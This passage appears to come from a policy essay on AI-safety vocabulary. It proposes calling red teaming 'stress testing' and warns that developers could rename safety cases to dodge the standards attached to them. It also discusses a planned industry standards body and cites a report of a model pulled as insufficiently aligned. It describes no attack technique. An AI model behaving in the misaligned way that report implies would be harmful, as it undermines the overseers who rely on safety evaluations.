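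Red teaming is the best candidate for renaming, and Khlaaf and Myers West have already supplied an alternative, "stress testing". "We stress-tested the model's refusals with 2,000 requests" describes the work plainly, and "red team" could then refer to exercises that test whether a company notices an intruder. However, a developer could also rename a practice to avoid the standards attached to the original term. If OpenAI renamed its safety cases "training reviews", critics would find it harder to argue that the reviews should meet the standards of nuclear power.

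For most public documents, the most practical first step is a definition that lists the gaps, because a developer can publish it now and improve the method later. If each company wrote its own definitions, comparisons would be difficult. OpenAI wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If developers alone write its definitions, they could make the loose meanings official, so regulators and safety engineers from other industries should have a say.

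Where a defense standard already defines a safety case, military buyers can reject any document that is called a safety case but does not meet the standard.
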